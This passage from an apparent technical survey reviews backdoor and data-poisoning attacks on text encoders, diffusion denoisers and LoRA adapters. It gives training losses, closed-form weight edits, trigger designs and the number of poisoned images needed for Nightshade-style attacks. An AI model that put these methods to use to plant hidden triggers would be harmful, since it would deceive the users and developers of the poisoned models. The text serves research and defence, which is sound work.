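Each system receives only the vector, which does not distinguish the image from $x^*$. Even if the owner of $f_i$ trains it only on clean data, the encoder does not change. The attacker does not need to know how $f_i$ works or even that it exists, but must choose an $x^*$ that is meaningful for the owner's task to control the result. The argument assumes that the owner does not fine-tune the encoder.

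Neither of these attacks would directly affect Stable Diffusion, because they put the trigger in an image and the backdoor in the image encoder, and Stable Diffusion uses only CLIP's text encoder. In Rickrolling the Artist, Struppek and colleagues extended the idea to text encoders and showed that the backdoor carries over to other systems. When they put a text encoder with 32 backdoors into an image search system without any further changes, searches containing a trigger returned pictures close to the attacker's targets.

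### Which attacks came first

Researchers attacked a text-to-image model before they attacked diffusion models without prompts. Struppek and colleagues published their attack on Stable Diffusion's text encoder in November 2022, a month before BadDiffusion. In BadDiffusion, Chou and colleagues cite the earlier attack and point out that it leaves the diffusion model itself unaltered, so theirs was probably the first attack on the denoiser. Chen, Song and Li also called theirs the first attack on diffusion models, although both of the others had already appeared.

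The papers' citations give little evidence that the attacks on image generators came from work on backdoors in federated learning or reinforcement learning, although both came early enough, in 2018 and 2019 respectively.

| Paper | Date | Main backdoor research cited | Backdoors in reinforcement or federated learning cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salem and colleagues | October 2020 | image classifiers, language models | none |
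| Rawat and colleagues | August 2021 | image classifiers, language models, BAAAN | none |
| Struppek and colleagues | November 2022 | image classifiers, language models, encoders | federated learning, in a list of affected fields |
| Chou and colleagues | December 2022 | image classifiers, GANs, Rickrolling | none |
| Chen, Song and Li | March 2023 | image classifiers, language models, GANs | one attack on a GAN trained by federated learning |

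The attacks on image generators seem to have come directly from work on classifiers, language models and encoders. The clearest evidence is from Struppek and colleagues, who credit their idea to the earlier work on non-Latin letters and adapted one of their measures of success from Carlini and Terzis. The BadDiffusion paper mentions reinforcement learning only as a use for diffusion models.

Citations record only the influences researchers chose to acknowledge, and ideas can also spread through conversations and shared colleagues. Nearly all of this work goes back to BadNets, which could explain most of the similarities between the fields. At least one later influence went the other way, as *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* describes BAGEL, which adapted the poisoning of contrastive models to federated learning.

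## Text-to-image experiments in which the attacker alters the model

In a text-to-image model, the attacker can put the trigger in the prompt instead of the noise. In the following experiments, the attacker has a copy of the finished model and can change its weights freely. The experiments therefore measure how much the attacker has to change, how reliably the trigger works and how well the model still handles ordinary prompts. Most used Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, which date from 2022 and have a single text encoder.

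### Retraining the text encoder

In Rickrolling the Artist, Struppek and colleagues changed only the text encoder. Their method starts with two copies of the clean encoder. One copy, the teacher, never changes. The other, the student, learns to match the teacher on ordinary prompts and to give a different answer when the prompt contains the trigger. Training combines two losses:

$$L_{\text{backdoor}}=\mathbb{E}_p\big[d\big(E(y),\,\tilde{E}(p\oplus\tau)\big)\big],\qquad L_{\text{utility}}=\mathbb{E}_p\big[d\big(E(p),\,\tilde{E}(p)\big)\big]$$

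Here $E$ is the teacher, $\tilde{E}$ is the student, $y$ is a text describing the target, and $d$ gets smaller as two encodings become more alike. The student is trained to minimise $L_{\text{utility}}+\beta L_{\text{backdoor}}$, with $\beta = 0.1$.

Suppose the target text is "A photo of Rick Astley dancing". When a prompt about a boat contains a Cyrillic "o", the backdoor loss pulls the student's output towards the teacher's encoding of the target text. When the same prompt is entirely in Latin letters, the utility loss pulls the student's output towards the teacher's encoding of that prompt. The attacker needs no images, because the teacher's text encodings serve as the training targets.

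This version replaces the whole prompt. Another version adds an attribute and keeps the rest of the scene. The teacher receives the original caption with one word replaced by the attribute, such as "black and white photo", and the student receives the original caption with a trigger character in the word that the attribute replaces.

One backdoor took about 100 seconds to install on a single graphics processor. Using more triggered captions made the backdoor stronger up to about 3,200 captions, but not beyond that. Struppek and colleagues measured strength mainly by how similar triggered prompts become to one another:

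$$z=\frac{\mu\big[\cos(\tilde{E}(p\oplus\tau),\tilde{E}(q\oplus\tau))\big]-\mu\big[\cos(\tilde{E}(p),\tilde{E}(q))\big]}{\sigma^2\big[\cos(\tilde{E}(p),\tilde{E}(q))\big]}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are different prompts, and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance over many pairs. If the trigger overrides every prompt, all triggered prompts get nearly the same encoding and $z$ is high. The score does not show whether they all moved to the right place, so the researchers also compared the encodings and the finished images with the target text.

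They installed up to 32 backdoors in one encoder, each with its own trigger character. With whole-prompt targets, adding more backdoors lowered the $z$ score and moved the encodings of clean prompts further from the originals. The triggers still reliably produced the intended pictures, and the encoder's accuracy on a standard image-recognition test dropped only slightly. FID improved even though the encoder had become less like the original, so FID may be a poor measure of this kind of damage.

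The attack sometimes left traces of the original prompt in the picture, and some prompts needed more than one altered letter. Adding an attribute sometimes failed for subjects with a very distinctive appearance, such as celebrities. *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) objects that users are unlikely to type look-alike letters and that simple software can find them. This criticism is fair, but the same method also works with emojis, names and ordinary words.

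### Retraining the denoiser

Zhai and colleagues argued that altering the text encoder gives an attacker limited control, because the image generation process stays the same. Their attack, BadT2I, fine-tunes the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and leaves the encoder unchanged. The trigger is an invisible zero-width space at the start of the prompt.

In the simplest version, triggered prompts produce a small picture in the upper left corner of the image. The backdoor loss is the normal training loss, computed on images with the patch pasted in and captions with the trigger added:

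$$L_{\text{bkd}}=\mathbb{E}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_{p,t},t,c_{\text{tr}})-\epsilon\big\|^2$$

where $z_{p,t}$ is the noisy latent of the patched image and $c_{\text{tr}}$ is the encoded caption with the trigger. A regularisation loss keeps the model close to a frozen clean copy $\hat{\epsilon}$ on ordinary captions $c$:

$$L_{\text{reg}}=\mathbb{E}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\hat{\epsilon}(z_t,t,c)\big\|^2$$

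Training minimises $\lambda L_{\text{bkd}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{reg}}$, with $\lambda$ set to 0.5.

The attacker can replace an object without editing any pictures. To turn dogs into cats, the attacker takes a photograph of a cat and rewrites its caption to describe a dog, with the trigger in front. The model is then trained to predict the same noise from this caption as the clean copy predicts from the true one. The experiment used 250 captioned images of each animal. The style version is similar, but the clean copy receives a caption that ends in a phrase such as "oil painting".

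| Backdoor target | Attack success rate | FID on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | – | 12.97 |
| Patch: landscape | 97.8% | 13.00 |
| Patch: smiling face | 88.5% | 13.30 |
| Patch: letter M | 98.8% | 13.44 |
| Dog becomes cat | 65.8% | 12.75 |
| Motorbike becomes bicycle | 73.0% | 12.95 |
| Black-and-white photo | 75.7% | 13.16 |
| Watercolour painting | 60.1% | 13.25 |
| Oil painting | 64.9% | 13.16 |

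The patch was easier to learn than a change of object or style. It took 2,000 training steps, or less than two hours on four graphics processors, while the others took 8,000 steps. Zhai and colleagues trained image classifiers for each target to determine whether an attack had succeeded.

The object backdoor also worked on words that never appeared in the backdoor training. For example, a triggered prompt about a "puppy" produced an image of a kitten. This suggests that the model had learned to swap the two concepts, not just the two words used in training.

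Common words were harder to use as a trigger. When the trigger was "I love diffusion", prompts containing only some of these words also produced the patch. The researchers fixed this by adding incomplete or misplaced copies of the phrase to the clean captions, so that only the full phrase at the start of a prompt activated the backdoor.

They also tested whether the backdoor would survive if a user fine-tuned the model. After 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the patch still closely matched the target, with a mean squared error of 0.068. The backdoor quickly disappeared when they put the trigger in front of ordinary captions during fine-tuning, and it weakened more slowly when they put the trigger at random positions. The test covered only the landscape patch, and patches were the strongest of the three backdoor types, so object and style backdoors might not last as long.

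The paper by Zhai and colleagues assumes an attacker who controls training, although its title refers to "data poisoning". They compared the patch attack with a version that had no regularisation loss and only mixed poisoned examples into the training data. This version gave a worse FID and a less accurate patch at every setting they tried, so their main results overstate what someone could achieve by supplying captioned images alone.

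### Removing concepts and marking ownership

A model's owner can use the same methods for protection. To remove a concept from a text encoder, Struppek and colleagues used the unwanted words as triggers and an empty text as the target attribute. Words associated with nudity then had no effect on the picture, but other phrases, such as "taking a shower", could still lead to nudity because the denoiser was still able to draw it. *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (2023) uses backdoors for a similar purpose in textual inversion, a method of teaching a model a new concept.

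A backdoor can also serve as a watermark. The owner trains the model to produce a particular image in response to a secret trigger, and can later try the trigger on a suspected copy. Zhai and colleagues suggest this use, and add that backdoors in private data could reveal whether someone had trained on it without permission, but they tested neither idea. An owner would benefit from the same persistence that helps an attacker, because a watermark has to survive fine-tuning.

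### Changing fewer weights

BadT2I fine-tunes all 859 million weights in the denoiser. Later studies found that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing far fewer weights, and sometimes without any training.

One shortcut is personalisation, which teaches a trained model a new person, object or style from a few pictures. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*, used personalisation methods to link a trigger to the attacker's target. The trigger can be a new token or an existing one. New tokens worked much better, plausibly because an existing word already has a meaning that the attacker must override.

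EvilEdit calculates new values for the matrices in the cross-attention layers. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, report that the attack takes less than one second, changes 2.2% of the parameters and succeeds up to 100% of the time. *REDEditing* (2025) summarises the principle, which in slightly different notation is

$$\min_{W'}\ \|W'c_{\text{tr}}-Wc_{\text{ta}}\|^2+\|W'-W\|^2$$

where $W$ is the original matrix, $W'$ is the edited one, and $c_{\text{tr}}$ and $c_{\text{ta}}$ are the encoded trigger and target. The first term makes the layer respond to the trigger as it used to respond to the target. The second keeps the edit small. Because both terms are simple squares, the problem has an exact solution, which for a single trigger vector is

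$$W'=W+\frac{W(c_{\text{ta}}-c_{\text{tr}})\,c_{\text{tr}}^{\top}}{1+\|c_{\text{tr}}\|^2}$$

For any other text vector $c$, the layer's output changes in proportion to $c_{\text{tr}}^{\top}c$, so the edit has a large effect on vectors that point in a similar direction to the trigger and none on vectors orthogonal to it. With this objective alone, a trigger such as "beautiful dog" could also affect prompts about ordinary dogs.

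BadBlocks still trains the model, but only part of it. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *BadBlocks*, froze almost the whole network and trained only certain layers near the output end of the denoiser. They measured the cost of one pass through 20,000 examples on the same graphics processor:

| Attack | Weights changed | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 859 million | 18.5 GB | 7.5 hours |
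| Rickrolling | 123 million | 7.0 GB | 3.2 hours |
| BadBlocks | 18 million | 5.6 GB | 1.4 hours |

BadBlocks' headline figures, 70% less memory and 80% less time, are relative to BadT2I. It uses only about 20% less memory than Rickrolling. The reported times also aren't how long each attack takes to install, since Struppek and colleagues installed Rickrolling in less than two minutes. The more important result is that an attacker can carry out BadBlocks with an ordinary gaming graphics card.

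BadBlocks succeeded at least 99.8% of the time on three models. FID rose from 17.98 to 18.78 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but fell slightly on the other two models. Wu and colleagues report that an attack on the whole denoiser at the same poisoning rate raised FID by 73.4%, whereas Zhai and colleagues saw increases of less than 4%. A missing regularisation loss might explain the difference.

In *BadBlocks*, training more blocks did not always strengthen the backdoor and sometimes weakened it. Training only one type of layer within a block was not enough. At poisoning rates below 10%, the model still produced the target but had difficulty generating it in high resolution. *STEDiff* also found considerable redundancy in backdoor attacks that fine-tune diffusion models, so the *BadBlocks* result is probably not specific to one set-up.

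### Malicious adapters

In all these attacks, the user has to download an altered model or text encoder. With a malicious adapter, the user can keep a clean model and add a small file that seems useful. An adapter leaves an existing matrix $W$ in place and adds a product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain only 12,288.

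Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When LoRA Betrays*, designed an attack called MasqLoRA for this situation. The attacker publishes an adapter that works as described, for example by drawing a particular car. If the user types "cool car" instead of "car", the model draws a cat. A trigger that users might type by chance can suit this attacker, though it would usually be a poor choice. Lyu and colleagues imagine adapters that spread advertising or propaganda, which only works if ordinary users activate the backdoor.

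The first attempt used a normal adapter trained on a mixture of 70% clean and 30% poisoned examples, and the attack succeeded only about 5% of the time. The proposed explanation is that "a car" and "a cool car" have very similar encodings but must produce completely different pictures. The two sets of examples therefore push the adapter's few weights in opposite directions, and training never reaches a solution that satisfies both.

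MasqLoRA adds a loss that acts directly on the text encoder:

$$L_{\text{con}}=(1-s_p)^2+(1+s_n)^2$$

Here $s_p$ is the cosine similarity between the trigger's new encoding and the clean encoding of the target ("cat"), and $s_n$ is its similarity to the clean encoding of the normal word ("car"). The loss pulls the trigger towards the target and away from its ordinary meaning. The method also gives more weight to the noisiest steps of the poisoned examples, because these determine the overall layout of the picture.

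| Adapter | Attack success, SD 1.5 | Clean CLIP score, SD 1.5 | Attack success, SDXL | Clean CLIP score, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0% | 32.36 | 0% | 32.61 |
| Trained on poisoned data only | 5.4% | 32.26 | 4.9% | 32.31 |
| MasqLoRA | 99.8% | 31.42 | 99.6% | 32.01 |

SDXL is a larger version of Stable Diffusion with two text encoders. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that can classify images, was the judge. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the malicious adapter had about 2.5 times as many weights as the benign one, but adapters vary in size, so few users would find this suspicious.

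Plain poisoned data can work in an adapter, despite the 5% result. VillanDiffusion also used an adapter, and invented words such as "mignneko" worked well as triggers. Such words have no ordinary meaning to conflict with the one the attacker adds. The failure that Lyu and colleagues found probably applies mainly to triggers that resemble a phrase the adapter must still handle normally.

### Different tests of the same attacks

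Two papers from 2026 re-tested some of these attacks to compare them with their own. Their results agree fairly well on which attacks succeed most often, but differ on how much the attacks degrade the images generated from clean prompts.

| Attack | Success, Lyu and colleagues | Clean CLIP score | Success, *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* | Clean CLIP score |
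|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | – | 33.12 | – | 26.44 |
| BadT2I | 75.2% | 28.45 | 53.6% | 27.09 |
| Personalisation | 82.5% | 27.43 | 74.5% | 25.15 |
| EvilEdit | 98.3% | 28.31 | 100% | 26.82 |

Lyu and colleagues found that all three attacks lowered the clean CLIP score by about five points. In the other comparison, BadT2I and EvilEdit scored slightly higher than the clean model. The clean models in the two comparisons also have very different scores, so the test prompts or the scoring must have differed. Researchers who present a new attack have little reason to tune the older ones carefully.

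EvilEdit's success rates of 98% and 100% are also much higher than the rates Lin and colleagues measured, which were at most 61.1%. A success rate therefore depends on the trigger, target and judge as well as the attack, so a difference of ten or twenty points between papers is weak evidence that one attack is better than another.

### Models with several text encoders

Stable Diffusion 3's denoiser uses the output of three text encoders (CLIP-L, CLIP-G and T5-XXL), so clean encoders might dilute the effect of a poisoned one. Chen and colleagues tested this by poisoning each encoder separately with the Rickrolling method and trying all seven combinations with at least one poisoned encoder.

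The number of encoders that had to be poisoned depended on the target. The table lists the smallest set that worked about as well as all three. The last two columns show the results when the researchers trained small adapters for these encoders instead of retraining them completely.

| Target | Encoders altered | Success, full retraining | Success, adapters | Weights in adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
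| Replace the whole prompt | all three | 97.8% | 99% | 11.4 million |
| Replace an object | CLIP-G | 100% | 99% | 6.3 million |
| Change the style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 99.6% | 100% | 8.1 million |
| Change an action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% | 77% | 8.1 million |

The three encoders have about 5.6 billion weights in total, so even the largest set of adapters is 0.2% of their size. These small adapters succeeded where the plainly poisoned ones of Lyu and colleagues failed, probably because the training objective specified the encoder's output directly. The trigger was also different. It was a Cyrillic letter, which has no everyday use that the adapter needs to preserve.

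Extra encoders gave some protection against an attack that replaces the whole picture, but not against one that turns a dog into something else. Chen and colleagues conclude that replacing the whole prompt requires poisoning all three encoders. However, poisoning only the two CLIP encoders achieved 70%, which would be enough for many attackers. Actions were the hardest target even with all three encoders poisoned, perhaps because the denoiser determines much of how figures interact.

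These tests are small. The whole-prompt and style results used 50 captions, all object attacks used the word "dog", and all action attacks used "pointing". The clean CLIP scores are hard to interpret because the unaltered model scored 15.03, about the same as the badly damaged IBA model in another study. FID is more informative here. With adapters it stayed between 24.29 and 25.01, compared with 24.46 for the clean model.

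### Triggers defined by meaning

Attackers have also moved from odd characters to everyday words as triggers. Dai and colleagues used words such as "cat", "hand" and "rider" in natural sentences. An attacker using "cat" has to overcome the strong association the model has already learned between the word and pictures of cats. Dai and colleagues did this by slightly altering the target image so that CLIP's representation of it moved closer to that of the triggered prompt. With ten such examples, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. However, common words make accidental activation more likely.

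*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes SemBD, an attack triggered by a combination of subject, action, object and scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, rather than by any particular word. The attacker writes 11 prompts with this meaning and trains the cross-attention matrices to respond to all of them as they would to the target. This extends the idea behind EvilEdit from one phrase to prompts that share a meaning.

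It works because similar prompts have similar encodings. If the encodings of two prompts, $T(p)$ and $T(q)$, differ by at most $\varepsilon$, then the keys computed from them satisfy

$$\|K(p)-K(q)\|\leq\varepsilon\,\|W_K\|$$

and the same holds for the values. An edit that redirects several versions of a sentence is therefore likely to redirect other versions that lie close to them. On 100 new prompts written by GPT-5, the attack succeeded every time. The success rate also stayed above 90% when the researchers fine-tuned the model on clean data.

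A region of meaning has no sharp edge, so similar prompts can activate the backdoor by mistake. Without any precautions, about 78% of prompts that expressed only part of the trigger did so on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 81% did on SDXL. The researchers added a loss that keeps the model's normal response to fragments of the trigger sentence, which reduced these figures to 3.0% and 5.7%. A second test, with rewritten prompts, gave less reassuring results:

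| Prompt | False activation, SD 1.5 | False activation, SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Subject missing | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| Action missing | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Object missing | 3.0% | 0% |
| Scene missing | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two parts missing | 0% | 2.0% |
| Related meaning | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated | 0% | 0% |

On SDXL, a user who asked for a cat chasing a butterfly without mentioning the garden would see the attacker's target nearly a third of the time, and one who happened to describe the full scene would almost certainly see it. The attacker no longer has to insert an unusual string into the prompt, but has less control over who activates the backdoor.

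On clean prompts, the backdoored model's FID was slightly better than the original model's. A second measure, which compares the two models' images, showed larger changes than EvilEdit caused. Individual images can therefore change noticeably even when FID stays near its original value.

### Damage to prompts without the trigger

*When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) shows that a backdoor can impair clean performance on prompts close in meaning to its target, although most papers in this section report that clean performance hardly changes. Chen and Zhu used the Rickrolling method to install a backdoor that adds a black-and-white style when the trigger is present. Given the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat" without the trigger, the altered model could produce a colour picture.

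To measure the effect, they compared 120 prompts that asked for black-and-white pictures with 120 that asked for the same subjects in neutral terms. For each prompt $p$, the drift score is

$$\mathrm{SDS}(p)=1-\cos\big(E(p),\,\tilde{E}(p)\big)$$

which is 0 if the clean and altered encoders agree perfectly. The average drift was 9.43 times as high for the black-and-white prompts as for the neutral ones. For a backdoor that adds blur, the ratio was 3.17.

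The pictures also matched their prompts less well. For the worst-affected black-and-white prompts, the CLIP similarity between image and text fell by 0.10, or about a third. Scores stayed close to their original values for neutral prompts and for prompts given to an encoder fine-tuned without a backdoor, so the damage was not a general effect of fine-tuning. The difference between the black-and-white and neutral groups was statistically significant ($p<0.001$).

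Standard tests don't detect this because they average over many unrelated captions. If one caption in a hundred specifies a black-and-white picture, and the similarity for each of these falls by 0.10, the average over all captions falls by only 0.001, for example from 0.300 to 0.299.

Chen and Zhu explain the damage by looking at how the encoder changes around the target. Write $\Delta(p)=\tilde{E}(p)-E(p)$ for the change at prompt $p$. For a prompt whose encoding input differs from the target's by a small amount $\delta$,

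$$\Delta(p_0+\delta)\approx\Delta(p_0)+J\delta$$

where $p_0$ is the target and the matrix $J$ describes how quickly the change grows with distance from it. The utility loss holds the target itself nearly in place, while the backdoor loss draws triggered prompts towards it and distorts the area around it. In their measurements, $J$ had a larger effect near the target style than elsewhere, and the distortion followed a few main directions. This fits the explanation, but does not prove that the two competing losses cause it.

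The evidence is much weaker for objects. With "dog" as the target, the average drift was 1.5 times as high for related prompts as for unrelated ones, and image quality showed no significant difference ($p=0.83$). Chen and Zhu's figures hardly support their argument that some dog prompts still suffered serious damage. The worst 5% of related prompts lost at least 0.026 in CLIP similarity, compared with 0.023 for unrelated prompts, and among the worst 1% the unrelated prompts did slightly worse.

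The damage also depends on how the attacker installs the backdoor. With textual inversion, which changes the encoder only by adding one learned token, nearly all clean prompts kept their scores. The re-tests of personalisation attacks found lower clean scores, but Lyu and colleagues list about 860 million affected weights for their re-test, which suggests they fine-tuned the whole denoiser. Chen and Zhu did not examine backdoors in the denoiser, such as BadT2I, so their results don't establish that those cause the same kind of drift.

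A style backdoor in a text encoder can fail the attacker's second condition on prompts that call for the target style, so a user who often works in that style might notice the fault without ever seeing the trigger. Chen and Zhu also point out that disabling the trigger would not repair the encoder, because the altered weights would still distort prompts without it.

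## Text-to-image experiments in which the attacker only supplies data

An attacker who only supplies data cannot change the training objective the way the BadT2I attacker does, and the poisoned examples may be mixed with hundreds of millions of clean ones. The main question is therefore how many poisoned examples the attacker needs to implant a backdoor.

### Corrupting an ordinary word

In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who can add a small number of image-text pairs to a training set and choose both the images and the captions. The attacker prepares the pairs with an openly available model and has no access to the victim's training. The attacker wants the victim's model to generate the wrong thing for a common word, for example a cat for every prompt containing "dog".

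This is targeted poisoning, not strictly a backdoor, because the fault affects every user who types the word and a single test prompt would reveal it. The experiments are still relevant to backdoors, because an attacker who plants one through data alone may also have to outweigh clean examples.

Before this work, poisoning seemed impractical because even 1% of a dataset of 600 million pairs is 6 million pictures. Shan and colleagues argued that an attacker targeting one concept, such as dogs, should consider the number of pictures related to that concept rather than the size of the whole dataset, because any one concept accounts for a very small part of the training data. They call this concept sparsity.

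They measured it by counting nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, an open collection of 600 million image-text pairs. Over 92% of the nouns each appear in fewer than 240,000 pairs (0.04%). When they also counted pairs with related words, such as "puppy" for "dog", over 92% of the nouns still had fewer than 1.2 million pairs each (0.2%).

The abstract of *Nightshade* puts the usual number of examples per concept "on the order of thousands". The measurements give much higher numbers for words that people often use in prompts:

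| Word | Share of captions | Pairs with the word | Pairs including related words |
|---|---|---|---|
| night | 0.22% | 1,320,000 | 10,140,000 |
| dragon | 0.049% | 294,000 | 624,000 |
| fantasy | 0.040% | 240,000 | 282,000 |
| anime | 0.027% | 162,000 | 216,000 |
| alien | 0.0087% | 52,000 | 72,000 |

"Alien" is the rarest of the ten common prompt words in the paper. "Thousands" may be right for rarer nouns, and it is right for one of the four models in the experiments, which had an average of 2,260 related clean pairs per attacked concept. The other three had already learned from an average of 986,000 pairs per concept.

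### Mislabelled pictures

Shan and colleagues trained the first of those models, a small one, from scratch on 1 million pairs. They downloaded the others, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, and trained them further on new data, as developers often do when they update a model. This update used 100,000 clean pairs according to the main text, but 50,000 according to the appendix. They attacked 121 concepts, made up of 91 objects and 30 art styles.

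The simplest attack used dirty-label poison, such as pictures of cats with captions about dogs. On the small model, 500 of these pairs gave an attack success rate of 77% when measured with CLIP and 82% when rated by people, and 1,000 pairs raised these rates to 92% and 98%. The downloaded models were harder to poison, needing 750 pairs for a rate of 85% and 1,000 for more than 90%. Styles were easier targets than objects, probably because a style affects the whole picture.

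An attack counts as a success here whenever the picture does not show what the prompt asked for, even if it does not show what the attacker chose. This is an easier test than most backdoor studies use. Clean models also produced pictures that did not match the prompt up to 8% of the time.

The 1,000 pairs were only 0.1% of the small model's training data, but they amounted to almost half the number of clean pairs about the concept. They were also easy to find, since a program that scores how well captions match pictures caught 89% of the mislabelled pairs while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones.

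### Disguised pictures

Nightshade improves on this attack in two ways. First, its poison samples are more consistent. Real pictures of dogs vary a great deal, so they push the model's weights in different directions and their effects partly cancel out. To reduce this variation, Shan and colleagues chose captions that centre on the target word and used a model to generate typical pictures of the replacement.

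The second is disguise. The poisoned image is a real photograph of a dog, with a correct caption and a faint change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|F(x+\delta)-F(x^{a})\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|<p$$

Here $x$ is the dog photograph, $x^a$ is a generated picture of a cat, $F$ is the part of the model that turns images into features, and $p$ limits how visible the change can be. The disguise works because a latent diffusion model trains on the encoder's compressed version of an image, not its pixels, so the denoiser receives something closer to a cat even though a person sees a dog.

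The attack success rate was 70% to 80% with 50 disguised images and above 84% on all four models with 200. The caption-matching program detected only 47% of the disguised images, while again flagging 10% of clean ones. Replacing every caption in the dataset with a machine-written one lowered the success rate by less than 6%, because the new captions for the disguised images usually mentioned a dog too. When the attacker prepared the images with a different model from the victim's, the success rate with 200 images was still between 72% and 90%.

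The damage spread to related words. After an attack on one word in SDXL with 100 images, prompts using the words closest in meaning failed 76% of the time. The rate was 69% for the next closest group, 22% for more distant words and 5% for the rest. Poisoning an art style also spoiled prompts that named only its artists. This spread makes it harder for users to avoid the poison by rewording a prompt, but it would also make a backdoor harder to hide.

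Attacks on many words at once damaged the whole model. Using 100 poisoned images for each of 250 words raised SDXL's FID from 15.0 to 39.6, and attacking 500 words raised it to 47.4, close to the 49.4 of a model that outputs random noise. The 250-word attack took 25,000 poisoned images, which is a fifth of the training data in the update if there were 100,000 clean pairs and a third if there were 50,000. The small model needed 500 poisoned words for similar damage, with poisoned images making up about 5% of its training data. Neither result comes close to showing that a few artists could disable a model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures.

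### What a hundred pictures had to overcome

*Nightshade* is best known for the finding that fewer than 100 poisoned images can change what SDXL generates for a given word. The model had learned each concept from a very large number of clean image-text pairs, but mostly before the poisoned images were added. If the new data had the same mix as the old, an update of 100,000 pairs would include only about 160 related to a given concept. The 100 poisoned images were therefore a large share of the update's data on that concept.

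Shan and colleagues also tested poison and clean data in direct competition. They added more clean pairs related to the target word to the small model's training set and measured how much poison a 90% success rate required. The amount grew in a straight line, at about 2% of the related clean pairs. If a dataset has $N$ pairs and a share $f$ of them relate to the word, the poison count is roughly

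$$n_{\text{poison}}\approx 0.02\,f\,N$$

For 2,260 related pairs, this gives about 45 poisoned images. For 986,000 it gives about 20,000, although that extrapolates far beyond the small model on which the trend was measured. Twenty thousand images would still be only 0.003% of 600 million, so concept sparsity does let the attack work with far fewer images than the older poisoning rates suggested. But if a dataset doubles in size and keeps the same mix of concepts, the attacker needs twice as many images.

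Later training on clean data removed the poison's effect only slowly. Stable Diffusion 2, attacked with 500 poisoned images, still failed on the target word 84% of the time after training on another 200,000 clean pairs.

### A tool for artists, and tools that undo it

Shan and colleagues designed Nightshade to protect artists. An artist can ask developers not to train on a picture, through opt-out lists or instructions to web crawlers, but nothing forces developers to comply, and the artist can rarely check whether they did. Poisoned pictures would give developers a reason to honor such requests, because training on them would damage the model. Glaze, an earlier tool, has the narrower purpose of protecting an artist's style from people who fine-tune a model on 10 to 20 of that artist's pictures. Corrupting what a model generates for a single word took about 800 images with Glaze's method.

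People downloaded the Nightshade app 250,000 times in its first five days. This figure measures demand for the tool, but not how many poisoned pictures reached a training set or whether they harmed a commercial model.

Shan and colleagues argued that Nightshade would be useful even if developers learned to detect it, because they would then leave the protected pictures out of their training data. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) weakened this argument. Anyone can run the protection tools and produce as many protected images as they like, and LightShed uses such images to learn what the added pattern looks like. It then recognises the pattern in new images and subtracts it. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and wrongly flagged no clean ones. Subtracting the pattern restores the image to its unprotected form, according to the University of Cambridge's account of the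 work. A developer who ignores an artist's wishes can therefore clean the picture and train on it.

Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need ...*, later gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with a short request to remove noise. This worked against six protection schemes in eight case studies, and it did better than LightShed against Mist, a tool similar to Glaze. They did not test Nightshade. Larger and newer editing models removed the protection better. Artists cannot strengthen the protection on pictures that others have already copied.

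The same cleaning should weaken disguised poison from a malicious attacker. It would do nothing against mislabelled pairs or attacks whose pictures contain no hidden pattern.

### A picture in pieces

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, describe SilentBadDiffusion, an attack of this last kind that makes a model reproduce a particular copyrighted picture that was never in its training data. They imagine an attacker who owns the picture and wants evidence for a lawsuit against the developer.

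Suppose the picture shows a striped lighthouse, a red boat and a crescent moon. The attacker separates these elements, writes a short description of each, and places each one in several new pictures with different surroundings. The boat might appear on a river in one picture and beside a factory in another. Every caption is accurate and contains the element's description. A model trained on these pictures learns to draw that exact boat when a prompt contains its description. If a prompt contains all the descriptions, the model may combine the elements into an image very close to the original.

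The attacker needs two conditions to hold:

$$S\big(\tilde{G}(y^{*}),\,x^{*}\big)>\delta,\qquad \max_{x\in D_{p}} S(x,\,x^{*})<\tau$$

where $S$ measures how similar two pictures are, $x^*$ is the protected picture, $y^*$ is the prompt that lists its elements, and $D_p$ is the set of poisoned images. The first condition requires the output to look like the protected picture. The second requires that no single poisoned image does, so that a search of the dataset for copies finds nothing.

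Unlike Nightshade, this attack is a backdoor. The trigger is a combination of descriptions that other users are unlikely to type. On ordinary prompts, the poisoned models had FID and CLIP scores similar to those of models fine-tuned on clean data.

Wang and colleagues measured similarity with a network that detects copied images, and counted a score above 0.5 as infringement. This threshold is debatable, because a pair of pictures from Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, scored 0.47 and so would not have counted. Wang and colleagues take that score as support for their threshold because it is close to 0.5.

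They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on poisoned data for each of 20 protected pictures in turn and generated 100 images per picture. At a poisoning rate of 10%, an average of 32.85% of the generated images infringed for Pokémon pictures and 47.61% for pictures from the image generator Midjourney. Adding a few unprotected pictures, taken apart in the same way, raised the Pokémon figure to as much as 66.29%. This supports their view that the attack relies on the model's ability to combine elements, though the attacker also supplies more data.

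### Correct captions with a hidden trigger

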